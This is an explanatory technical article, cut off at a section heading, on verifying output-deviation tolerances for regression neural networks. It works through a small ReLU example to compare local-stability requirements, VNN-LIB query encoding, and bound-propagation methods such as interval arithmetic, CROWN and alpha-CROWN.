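# Verifying how far a regression network's output can move when its input is perturbed

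## What a regression network must keep stable, and what a classifier must

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a network's outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a given set. Most work in the field concerns small disturbances of the input, such as sensor noise, a change in brightness between camera images, or a few pixels altered by an attacker. Engineers want a guarantee about how these disturbances affect the output. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness to such disturbances the most-studied correctness property of neural networks.

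The right guarantee depends on the kind of output. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "airplane", and its users normally want the label to stay the same. A regression network predicts one or more real numbers, such as the stress in an aircraft part, the temperature of a river, or the remaining life of a component. Its users want those numbers to stay within a certain distance of their original values, and somebody has to choose that distance.

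### A small network and a box of inputs

In a feed-forward network, each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and usually applies an activation function. A very popular one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Since ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into pieces and the output follows a single linear formula on each.

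A network with two inputs, two ReLU nodes and one output is small enough to check by hand:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2

At the nominal input x0 = (1, 0), both nodes have the value 1 and the output is 0. Suppose each input can move by up to 0.75 in either direction. This limit is the input radius, ε = 0.75, and the input region is the set of inputs with x1 between 0.25 and 1.75 and x2 between −0.75 and 0.75.

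The region is a box because the example measures input changes in the L∞ norm, which takes the largest change in any single coordinate. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a vector, and other norms give other regions. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes in all coordinates. The corner (1.75, 0.75) is at L∞ distance 0.75 from x0, but at L2 distance of about 1.06 and L1 distance 1.5, so it would lie outside the L2 or L1 region with the same ε. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 works on verification, describes L∞ as widely used.

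Using a single ε for all coordinates also assumes that the inputs have comparable scales. In *Assessment of Neural Networks for Stream-Water-Temperature Prediction*, Mohr, Drainas and Geist (2021) normalised air temperature in degrees, river flow in cubic metres per second and the day of the year before feeding them to their networks.

Four points of the box show how the small network behaves. The last column adds 2 to the output, for use below.

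| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y | y + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0.75) | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (1, −0.75) | 0.25 | 1.75 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

When both nodes are positive, y equals 2·x2. At the corner (0.25, 0.75), the sum inside the second node is −0.5, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the output is only 1, even though x2 is the same as at (1, 0.75). Over the whole box, the output ranges exactly from −1.5 to 1.5. The table shows that it reaches both ends, and we prove later, using exact search, that it never goes beyond them.

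### Two requirements on the same box

A classifier computes one score per class and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define local robustness as having the same top-scoring class at every point within ε of the original input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states this in terms of margins, where a margin is the predicted class's score minus a rival's. Every margin must stay positive across the region, which is equivalent to the first definition except when scores tie. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) appends a linear layer to the network to compute the margins, so a proof only has to bound the enlarged network's outputs.

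High accuracy on test data does not imply this property. Le and Cao trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For ε = 0.007, a leading verifier could prove robustness at an average of 54.3% of 100 test inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks.

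For a regression network f the corresponding property is local stability:

|f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ δ for every x in the input region.

The left-hand side is the output deviation, and δ is the output tolerance, the largest deviation the requirement accepts. The name "local stability" appears in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) and in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024), a study from Airbus. "Local" means that a proof at one x0 gives no guarantee around another.

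The small network can serve as an example of both a classifier and a regression network. Suppose first that it is part of a classifier with two classes, A and B, whose scores are h1 + 2 and h2. The margin of A over B is then y + 2. At the nominal input, A scores 3 and B scores 1. At (1, −0.75), the worst point of the box in the table, A scores 2.25 and B scores 1.75. Since y is at least −1.5 throughout the box, the margin is at least 0.5, and the classifier is robust on the whole box.

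Suppose instead that y is a predicted quantity that may move by at most δ = 1. The same network violates this requirement on the same box, because the output moves by 1.5 at (1, 0.75). With δ = 1.6, the requirement holds by a margin of 0.1.

A single input, called a counterexample, was enough to refute δ = 1, but proving δ = 1.6 means covering infinitely many inputs, which sampling cannot do. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. An unsound tool might pass δ = 1 because it never tested an input that violates it. A method is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete method may stop without an answer even when the property is true, as it is for δ = 1.6.

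Meng and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm runs in manageable time on every large instance. Many tools therefore give up completeness and keep soundness.

### Where the tolerance comes from

A classifier's scores determine its tolerance, so nobody has to choose one. At x0, class A leads by 2, so the label stays the same if the margin falls by less than 2 or rises by any amount. At another nominal input, the lead would be different, and so would the tolerance.

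Regression outputs have no such threshold. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) and *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) both note that regression has no natural margin, so an attacker can aim for the largest output deviation. This may not work against a classifier. In the example, going from (1, 0) to (1, 0.75) changes the output as much as any move within the box, but it raises the margin from 2 to 3.5, putting class A further ahead.

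The value of δ has to come from the application. Ducoffe and colleagues took theirs from specialists in aircraft structures who were helping to develop the maintenance system. A draft international standard on statistical testing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), likewise calls for thresholds to be set before the assessment, based on the task, the domain and the specific use. Choosing δ is hard, and Albarghouthi counts himself among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification. The proof for 1.6 is useful only if an error of 1.6 is harmless in the system that uses the prediction.

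The tolerance also has units, whereas a classifier's label does not depend on the scale of its scores. Multiplying both class scores by 100 raises the smallest margin in the example from 0.5 to 50, but A still has the higher score everywhere, so the verdict is unchanged. Applying the same increasing function to every score also preserves their order. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, preserves it too, so a proof about the raw scores is enough to establish the label. The size of a margin therefore means little by itself, because the label depends only on the margin's sign.

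For a regression network, the size of the output deviation matters, so the tolerance δ must be in the same units as the output. If y is a temperature, a deviation of 1.5 in degrees Celsius becomes 2.7 in degrees Fahrenheit, and a δ of 1.6 must become 2.88 for the requirement to stay the same. Developers often train networks on normalised outputs, so it is easy to forget to convert a tolerance from physical units before checking it against the network.

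### Some change is correct

An ideal classifier gives the same answer for every input in a class, while an ideal regression network's output changes whenever the true quantity does. Nguyen and Raff drew this contrast early, in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018). They observed that the provable defences of the time relied on a classifier's prediction not changing at all under small perturbations, and said it was not obvious how to extend those defences to regression.

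Part of that difficulty has a simple answer. Since f(x0) is a fixed number, local stability is the same as two conditions that look just like margins:

δ − (f(x) − f(x0)) ≥ 0
δ + (f(x) − f(x0)) ≥ 0

An extra linear layer can compute both left-hand sides, as it does for class margins. In the example with δ = 1.6, they are 1.6 − y and 1.6 + y, and neither drops below 0.1. Methods for bounding margins can therefore also bound output deviations, provided that the tool accepts a requirement in this form.

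A tolerance still does not distinguish wanted from unwanted change. Suppose the true quantity in the example is 2·x2. The network's output of 1.5 at (1, 0.75) is then correct, yet it makes the network fail a requirement of δ = 1. A network that always returned 0 would satisfy every δ but be wrong by 1.5 at that point. Nguyen and Raff likewise note that constant functions are useless even though no perturbation can change their output.

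A constant classifier is also perfectly robust and useless, so the contrast between classification and regression is not absolute. An unchanged label is not always the right requirement either. Meng and colleagues point out that a strong enough perturbation turns the input into something different, for which a new label is reasonable. A classifier has this problem only near the true boundary between classes, but a regression network has it wherever the target has a slope. δ must therefore allow for the legitimate change in the target over the region as well as the error that the application can tolerate.

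### One name for two properties

Much of the literature calls both properties robustness. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) uses the term "standard local robustness property" for a bound of δ on the output deviation of a regression network that locates the centre of a path in a camera image. Mohr and colleagues also use the word robustness for a bound on the change in predicted water temperature, but they note that the classifier's definition cannot carry over unchanged. Their bound is a strict inequality, so the worked example would fail it at δ = 1.5 but satisfy a bound of "at most δ".

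The international standards use these terms differently. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which covers formal methods, uses "stability" for the extent to which an output remains the same and "sensitivity" for the extent to which it varies. It recommends a stability criterion for decisions such as classification. For regression, it also allows stability criteria but describes a sensitivity criterion, usually a threshold on variation, as especially well suited. An engineer who follows the standard may therefore call "sensitivity" what Ducoffe and colleagues call local stability. The formula is a safer guide than the name, although the symbols vary too. Zhang and Frank, for example, write δ for the input change and ε for the output tolerance.

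The shared name reflects the field's focus on classifiers. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls local robustness a widely studied safety property and defines it only in terms of the classification output. Meng and colleagues found that most of the studies they considered dealt with classifiers and limited their own definition to that case, mentioning only in passing that a continuous output calls for a "tolerant" version. In 2018 Nguyen and Raff found relatively few works on attacks against regression, and in 2026 Zhang and Frank still described certification as well established for classifiers and less explored for regression. None of these remarks is a systematic count, and researchers who work on regression have a reason to stress the gap, but the remarks agree across eight years and several research communities.

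Mohr and colleagues encountered this imbalance when they wanted guaranteed bounds on their river temperature predictions and found that many verification tools supported only classification networks. DeepPoly was designed to check whether a label stays the same, so they adapted it to report the interval of values that the prediction could take.

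## Ways of writing an output-deviation bound

Local stability, as defined above, applies one tolerance δ to one output and measures the change from the prediction at x0. Engineers also write tolerances as percentages, limits in one direction, or fixed ranges, and many regression networks have several outputs. The form used affects which networks pass, but it has much less effect on the verification tool because most of these forms lead to the same kind of query.

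### Forms for a single output

The local-stability condition |f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ δ sets an absolute tolerance, which is the same whatever the network predicts. A relative tolerance grows with the prediction:

|f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ r·|f(x0)|

Here r is a fraction such as 0.05. At any one x0, a relative tolerance is equivalent to an absolute tolerance δ = r·|f(x0)|, which varies with the nominal input. A relative tolerance becomes too strict when f(x0) is near zero. In the worked example f(x0) = 0, so no value of r permits any change. Ducoffe and colleagues avoid this by using an absolute limit for small predictions and a relative one for larger ones.

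A one-sided tolerance limits only rises, or only falls:

f(x) − f(x0) ≤ δ

A one-sided limit suits a quantity such as remaining life, where an overestimate can leave a worn part in service but an underestimate only brings its replacement forward. If both directions matter but not equally, the requirement can set a different limit for each. If δ = 0 and the region contains only inputs that indicate more wear than x0, the one-sided requirement means that more wear never raises the predicted life, which is a local form of monotonicity. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of remaining-life networks from Collins Aerospace that comes with both robustness and local monotonicity requirements.

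A fixed safe range leaves out f(x0) altogether:

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cruise-control network that suggests an acceleration. The acceleration must lie between −3 and 1 for every speed from 0 to 50, relative speed from −50 to 50 and distance from 0 to 150. One requirement like this can cover the whole operating range, but it does not limit sensitivity. A network could pass even if its output jumped from −3 to 1 after a tiny change in distance, while a network whose output moved only from 0.95 to 1.05 would fail because 1.05 is above the limit.

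The table shows which outputs each form accepts at two nominal predictions.

| Requirement | Accepted if f(x0) = 20 | Accepted if f(x0) = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, δ = 2 | 18 to 22 | −1.6 to 2.4 |
| Relative, r = 0.05 | 19 to 21 | 0.38 to 0.42 |
| One-sided, rise of at most 1 | 21 or less | 1.4 or less |
| Fixed range, 0 to 25 | 0 to 25 | 0 to 25 |

### Several outputs

When a network has m outputs, the simplest approach is to give each one its own tolerance:

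|fi(x) − fi(x0)| ≤ δi for i = 1, …, m

The alternative is a single limit on a norm of the whole vector of changes:

‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ δ

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define robustness as a bound on the norm of the output change. The choice of norm can determine whether a change is within the tolerance. If two outputs move by 3 and 4, the change is 4 in the L∞ norm, 5 in L2 and 7 in L1, so it is within a tolerance of 4.5 only under L∞. The outputs also need a common scale, since adding a change in temperature to a change in pressure has no physical meaning. The L2 norm is a natural choice when the outputs are coordinates of a position, because it then measures actual distance.

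An L∞ limit of δ means that each output can change by at most δ. An L2 limit has a curved boundary, which no finite set of linear conditions can reproduce exactly. One safe substitute is to prove that each of the m outputs changes by at most δ/√m, which guarantees the L2 limit but is stricter. For two outputs and δ = 5, this condition allows each output to change by about 3.54, so it rejects changes of 3 and 4, although their L2 distance of 5 meets the limit.

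### Distance from x0, or between any two points

Local stability compares each perturbed input with x0. A stronger requirement compares every pair of points in the region:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for every x and x′ in the input region

A proof of the centred requirement also gives a weaker pairwise bound of 2δ, because f(x) and f(x′) are each within δ of f(x0). The worked example reaches this bound. Its output stays within 1.5 of the nominal value of 0, but it reaches both 1.5 and −1.5, which are 3 apart.

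The centred bound limits how far one noisy reading can shift a prediction from its noise-free value. A controller that reacts to the difference between successive predictions needs the pairwise bound, because noise can push one reading up and the next down.

For a single output, the largest pairwise distance is the width of the output range. Many tools report an interval [l, u] that contains every possible output. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a software example on aircraft collision avoidance, uses the width u − l as a bound on |f(x) − f(x0)|. This is sound because both values lie in the interval, but the bound can be twice the largest actual deviation. In the worked example the width is 3, which is too large to confirm δ = 1.6. The larger of u − f(x0) and f(x0) − l is a tighter bound, equal to 1.5 in this case, and needs only one extra run of the network.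 The two bounds are equal only when f(x0) lies at an end of the interval. The width does suit the MathWorks example's main aim of bounding the change between any two nearby points across the whole input domain.

### Reusing tools built for classifiers

Verification tools usually look for a counterexample, so they need the requirement in negated form. With separate tolerances for m outputs, an input is a counterexample if, for at least one output i,

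fi(x) > fi(x0) + δi or fi(x) < fi(x0) − δi

Each fi(x0) is a fixed number, so the requirement is violated exactly when at least one of 2m linear conditions holds, and a tool proves stability by ruling out all of them. A regression network with one output has two such conditions, and the Airbus network, which predicts 81 stresses, has 162. A classifier with K classes has K − 1, one per margin, so a ten-class digit classifier has nine.

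Ducoffe and colleagues encode a violation of the bound directly in their exact solver. Each output has two binary variables, one for each limit, and at least one of the 162 variables must be true. If the solver finds no solution, the network is stable around that input. The conditions include equality, so an output that moves by exactly δ counts as a violation. The solver can therefore reject a network that just meets its tolerance, but it cannot pass one that exceeds it.

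Regression conditions are in one respect easier to check than classification margins. Each involves a single output and a constant, so the exact range of each output settles the requirement. A margin involves two outputs that vary together. In the worked example, class A's score ranges from 2 to 4.5 over the box and class B's from 0 to 2.5. Because these ranges overlap, they cannot prove that the label is stable, even though A leads by at least 0.5 at every point. Classifier tools therefore bound the difference between the scores.

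### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the standard format for these queries. A VNN-LIB file holds the conditions on inputs and outputs, and a separate file in the ONNX format holds the network. In the annual tool competition, VNN-COMP, the conditions describe a counterexample. For the worked example with δ = 1.6, the conditions in version 1.0 are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.25))
(assert (<= X_0 1.75))
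(assert (>= X_1 -0.75))
(assert (<= X_1 0.75))
(assert (or (>= Y_0 1.6) (<= Y_0 -1.6)))
```

VNN-LIB indices start at zero, so X_0 and X_1 stand for x1 and x2. The first four lines define the box, and the last requires the output to violate the tolerance. If no input satisfies all five lines, the query is unsatisfiable and the network is stable. If 1.6 is replaced with 1, the input (1, 0.75) satisfies all five lines, which shows that the network violates the requirement.

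Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users have to negate the requirement by hand. If the last line mistakenly had "and" instead of "or", the query would require an output that is both at least 1.6 and at most −1.6. No network can produce such an output, so a sound tool would report every network as stable. The files are also long; Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that a one-line robustness formula for an image classifier becomes a couple of thousand lines. They describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which users write the requirement closer to its mathematical form and software generates the queries.

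The file contains only the resulting limits, not δ or f(x0), so a relative tolerance, a one-sided tolerance and a fixed safe range all produce the same kind of file with different numbers. Retraining a network usually changes f(x0), so the developers must then generate the file again. Otherwise the tool checks the new network's outputs against limits computed from the old network's prediction.

VNN-LIB 1.0 also allowed only one network, with one input and one output array, so it could not directly compare two runs of the same network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that users worked around this by merging networks into one file before verification. The tool then checked a different file from the one in use, and could not share bounds between the copies.

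Limits that depend on the input were also a problem. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the output of an aircraft taxiing controller has to stay close to a linear function of its inputs:

A·x + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + u

The benchmark adds a connection that carries the inputs through to the output, and a linear layer that combines the two. Its creators attributed this workaround to a limitation of VNN-LIB. Bounding the combination is useful for regression because it allows the output to follow an expected trend. In the worked example, the output stays within 0.5 of the line 2·x2 throughout the box, although it moves by up to 1.5 from its nominal value.

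Accounts differ on whether the format ruled out such arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Both groups agree that version 1.0 had no precise syntax and that tools accepted different variants of it, so a benchmark author could not count on every tool to read an expression that mixed inputs and outputs.

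*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and VNN-COMP first used it in 2026. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a precise meaning for each query. A query can include several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values inside a network. The keyword "equal-to" declares that two networks are copies of the same file, which allows a tool to reuse its bounds. Users can then write local stability almost directly, by fixing the input of one copy at x0, letting the input of the other range over the region, and comparing the two outputs. They don't need to calculate f(x0) in advance or update it after retraining. With two copies, users can also compare the outputs for any two nearby inputs across a whole domain.

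The grammar includes multiplication, so a query can express an L2 limit as a sum of squares, although a tool may not support such a query. Version 2.0 also requires the user to state the number type. Many tools model the network in exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks use rounded floating-point arithmetic, so a proof for one may not hold for the other. A user who declares the type "real" is explicitly accepting this risk.

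Adoption of version 2.0 was quick but is still partial. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not support a construct. Four benchmarks, with 200 of the 3,618 problems, came only in version 2.0.

### Tolerances that no accurate model can meet

A requirement can be correctly written and still be impossible for an accurate model to satisfy. Suppose the true quantity is y = a·x, and the single input x can move by up to ε. The true value then changes by up to |a|ε, so an exact model fails whenever the allowed output deviation δ is smaller than |a|ε.

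One of the 2026 competition benchmarks stays within this limit. Its network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the image. The correct estimate equals the requested distance, so a = 1. According to Ladner and colleagues, the permitted output range has the same centre as the range of requested distances and is slightly wider.

With several inputs, the contributions add up. If y = a1x1 + … + anxn and input i can move by εi, the largest change in y is

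|a1|ε1 + … + |an|εn

Writing the bound in percentages can easily hide that the target function itself changes by more than the tolerance. Take y = 30x1 − 10x2 at the point (1, 1), where y = 20, and let each input vary by 5%. Raising x1 to 1.05 adds 1.5, and lowering x2 to 0.95 adds 0.5. The output rises by 2, which is 10% of 20. A 5% output tolerance allows a change of only 1, so a model that reproduces the formula exactly fails the bound.

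The cause is the subtraction. The two terms have sizes 30 and 10, and noise of 5% acts on each in full, for a total of 5% of 40. The terms partly cancel in the output, which is only 20, so the percentage doubles. In general, relative noise in the inputs of a linear formula grows by the factor

(|a1x1| + … + |anxn|) / |a1x1 + … + anxn|

If all the terms have the same sign, the factor is 1, and a 5% output tolerance is just wide enough for 5% input noise. For 30x1 − 29x2 at (1, 1), the terms nearly cancel and the factor is 59, so 5% input noise can change the output by 295%. The output can change by a larger percentage than the input even without cancellation. If y is the cube of a single input, a 5% rise in the input raises y by almost 16%.

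If the true value changes by more than the tolerance δ within the region, a network can meet δ only by being inaccurate, and training it harder to meet δ makes it less accurate. In the first example, the true value changes by 2 between (1, 1) and the worst corner, but δ = 1 lets the network's output change by at most 1. The errors at those two points must make up the difference of at least 1, so the network is wrong by at least 0.5 at one of them. In general, if D is the largest true change from x0 within the region, any network that meets δ has an error of at least (D − δ)/2 somewhere in the region.

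Using the same percentage for input noise and output tolerance is a risky default. Ducoffe and colleagues used 5% for both in their relative limit, while noting that experts could refine the values. Even an exact model could fail this limit, depending on how the loads combine to produce each stress. Loads that act in opposite directions can partly cancel, so a 5% change in each load can change the stress by more than 5%.

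### Deriving a tolerance

Physics and sensor noise set the lowest reasonable value of δ. The sensor's specification gives ε, and the physical relationship gives D, the true change that this noise can cause. If there is no simple formula for D, engineers can run a simulation at perturbed inputs. A limited number of runs may miss the largest change, but one run in which the true output moves by more than δ shows that δ is too small.

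The bound δ should also allow for the network's own error. If its predictions are within e of the truth throughout the region, its output moves by at most D + 2e. In the example, D = 2, so any network accurate to within 0.5 passes at δ = 3. At δ = 2, an exact network passes, but one with small errors may fail.

The shape of the input region also matters. The box in the example includes the corner where x1 is 5% high and x2 5% low. If both inputs come from one instrument whose only fault is a shared scaling error, they rise and fall together, so this corner never occurs and the output changes by only 5%. A constraint linking the two inputs describes this noise better than a wider tolerance does.

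The system that receives the prediction sets the highest acceptable value. Demarchi and colleagues took their acceleration limits from the production controller that the network was meant to imitate. The tolerance can also apply to the consequences of a prediction. In a power-grid benchmark in the 2026 competition, a regression network predicts how to operate the grid, and additional layers calculate how far the prediction violates physical and operating limits such as line capacity. The tolerance applies to the violation, so each predicted value doesn't need its own δ. However, Ladner and colleagues report that the size of the input change and the violation threshold were chosen based on whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. Thresholds chosen this way help compare tools, but they are not evidence of what a grid can safely tolerate.

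Sometimes the lowest reasonable bound is higher than the highest acceptable one. If the receiving system in the linear example can accept a change of only 1, but sensor noise changes the true quantity by 2, no accurate network will meet the requirement. The fix then has to be outside the network, such as a receiving system that tolerates more variation or sensors with at most 2.5% noise.

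## Proofs from guaranteed output ranges

Bound propagation can prove a tolerance without testing individual inputs. It computes a range [l, u] that is guaranteed to contain the output for every input in the region. If the whole range lies within δ of f(x0), the network is stable in that region. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls the technique a key ingredient of state-of-the-art verifiers.

The computed range is usually wider than the set of outputs the network can produce, so bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. The methods below differ mainly in how much they overestimate this set.

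### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic, also known as interval bound propagation, gives each node a lower and an upper bound computed from the bounds of the layer before. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, it sets each input to whichever end of its interval makes the sum largest. ReLU never decreases, so the method simply applies it to both ends. In the example, write z1 and z2 for the sums that enter the two ReLUs, which are called pre-activations:

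z1 = x1 + x2 lies in [0.25 − 0.75, 1.75 + 0.75] = [−0.5, 2.5]
z2 = x1 − x2 lies in [0.25 − 0.75, 1.75 + 0.75] = [−0.5, 2.5]
h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2.5]
y = h1 − h2 lies in [0 − 2.5, 2.5 − 0] = [−2.5, 2.5]

Every interval except the last is exact. The subtraction makes the last one too wide, because an output of 2.5 would need h1 = 2.5 and h2 = 0 at the same input, and h1 reaches 2.5 only at (1.75, 0.75), where h2 = 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both nodes depend on the same x1 and x2. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls this weakness the dependency problem. In a deep network the error builds up, since each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

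The method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, because a layer with weights W and constants b turns intervals with centre c and half-width r into intervals with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the method to regression networks that stand in for models of physical systems.

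### Two lines for each ReLU

A method can give tighter ranges by keeping the output as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible, so that terms in the same input can cancel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced such a method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. According to MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, CROWN is equivalent to DeepPoly, the method that Mohr and colleagues adapted for river temperatures.

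Suppose a pre-activation z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU returns z, and if u is at most zero, it returns 0. Both cases are already linear. Only an unsettled ReLU, with l below zero and u above it, needs an approximation, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

a·z ≤ h ≤ (u / (u − l))·(z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. The slope a of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. CROWN's adaptive rule keeps the area between the lower line and the ReLU small by setting a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise.

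In the example both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2.5], so for both nodes

z ≤ h ≤ (5/6)z + 5/12

To bound y = h1 − h2 from above, CROWN uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2, because h2 has a minus sign. It then replaces z1 and z2 with their formulas:

y ≤ (5/6)z1 + 5/12 − z2
y ≤ −(1/6)x1 + (11/6)x2 + 5/12

A linear formula takes its largest value over a box at a corner, here (0.25, 0.75), where it equals 1.75. Changing the sign of x2 swaps the two nodes and reverses the sign of y, so the lower bound is −1.75. This range is much narrower than the one from interval arithmetic because most of x1 has cancelled.

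The last step also has a closed form. At x0 = (1, 0), the formula equals 0.25, and the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 2. Moving each input by up to 0.75 can therefore add at most 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. For an L2 region, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector replaces this sum.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. It needs l and u for every unsettled ReLU before it can draw the lines. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025), a presentation of Airbus's bound-propagation library, describes getting them either from a quick forward pass, for instance with interval arithmetic, or by applying the same backward procedure to each hidden node. The second method gives tighter bounds but is slower. For m layers of n nodes, Zhang and colleagues give a running time proportional to m²n³, and bounded networks of over 10,000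 nodes in about a minute on one processor core.

An earlier Airbus presentation, *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), rates backward propagation as more accurate than forward propagation but poorly suited to networks with very many outputs, such as image generators. Each output needs its own upper and lower formula. The Airbus stress network needs only 162 formulas, but a network that outputs an image needs two for every pixel.

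### Choosing the lower slope

Any lower slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a tool can search for the best one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this with gradient-based optimisation, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. The method is now called α-CROWN. In the example, with slope a for h2, the upper bound becomes

y ≤ (5/6 − a)x1 + (5/6 + a)x2 + 5/12

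Its largest value over the box is 2.5 − a for slopes up to 5/6, and 1.25 + 0.5a for steeper ones. The best choice is a = 5/6, where x1 drops out and the bound is 5/3, or about 1.667.

CROWN's rule chose a = 1 because it treats each ReLU separately, without accounting for how the nodes combine later. An older method, Fast-Lin, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, so it would have found 1.667 here without any search. That advantage is specific to this example, and on larger image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues' adaptive rule certified input radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

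MathWorks demonstrates the effect on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. When both aircraft speeds are uncertain by 3%, CROWN proves that the advice stays the same. At 8%, CROWN can prove this only after the user splits the input region in half, while α-CROWN can prove it without the split. The example uses a classifier, but the same software has a function that returns output bounds, which regression users need.

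### Why a tolerance can be harder to prove than a label

The table applies each range to the two requirements from the worked example, the classifier's margin y + 2 and the regression network's δ = 1.6.

| Method | Range of y | Margin y + 2 is at least | Proves the label? | Proves δ = 1.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.5 | No | No |
| CROWN | −1.75 to 1.75 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
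| α-CROWN | −1.667 to 1.667 | 0.333 | Yes | No |
| True range | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | (true) | (true) |

Both requirements hold, and both concern the same number on the same box. CROWN proves only the first, because its lower bound is 0.25 too low but still keeps the margin positive. The second sets a tolerance of 1.6, only 0.1 above the true deviation, so even α-CROWN does not prove it, because its bound is 0.167 too high.

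How hard a network is to verify depends mainly on the slack between the true worst case and the limit. A classifier whose margin at x0 was only 1.6 would be just as hard to verify. Training usually increases a classifier's margins, and there is no need to limit them, but a regression tolerance has to stay small enough that output changes within it are harmless in the application.

A failed proof is more informative for regression, however, because it still gives a bound. CROWN has proved that the output moves by at most 1.75, and α-CROWN that it moves by at most 1.667. The engineer can check whether either bound is acceptable for the application before running a more computationally demanding analysis.

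*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a leading tool that tries to prove F(x) > 0 over a box. The tool can therefore check the upper and lower limits of a regression tolerance separately. If the linear bound is inconclusive, it splits the box and tries again.

### What stops the bound at 1.667

Xu and colleagues explain that with fixed values of l and u, the best slopes give the same result as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For each unsettled ReLU, the program allows any point in the triangle formed by the upper line and the two pieces of the ReLU itself. In the example, the program reaches its maximum at the input (0.75, 0.75). The lower line is exact there because z2 = 0, but the upper line gives 1.667 instead of 1.5 at z1 = 1.5. No choice of lower slope can remove this error, because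 it comes entirely from the upper line. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can sometimes beat the linear program because it also tightens l and u in the hidden layers.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this limit matters. They used more than 22 processor-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for image classifiers. The best possible relaxed bounds barely narrowed the gap between what existing fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. This suggests that, for regression, tuning the lines better will often not be enough when δ is close to the true deviation.

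*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit with a tighter description of each single node. The triangle treats h1 as a function of the sum z1 and ignores which inputs produced that sum. In the example, a bound that uses the inputs directly is

h1 ≤ x1 + (2/3)x2 + 1/4

At the four corners of the box, h1 is 0, 1, 1 and 2.5, and the right-hand side is at least as large at each. Because the ReLU of a weighted sum is convex, a linear upper bound that holds at every corner holds throughout the box. Combining this bound with h2 ≥ x1 − x2 gives y ≤ (5/3)x2 + 1/4, which is at most 1.5. With the mirror-image lower bound, this proves δ = 1.6. Bounds for deeper layers are rarely this tight, because the tool has only an enclosure of the values that enter them. Most current tools tighten their bounds by splitting the problem into cases instead.

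### Sets that keep the outputs together

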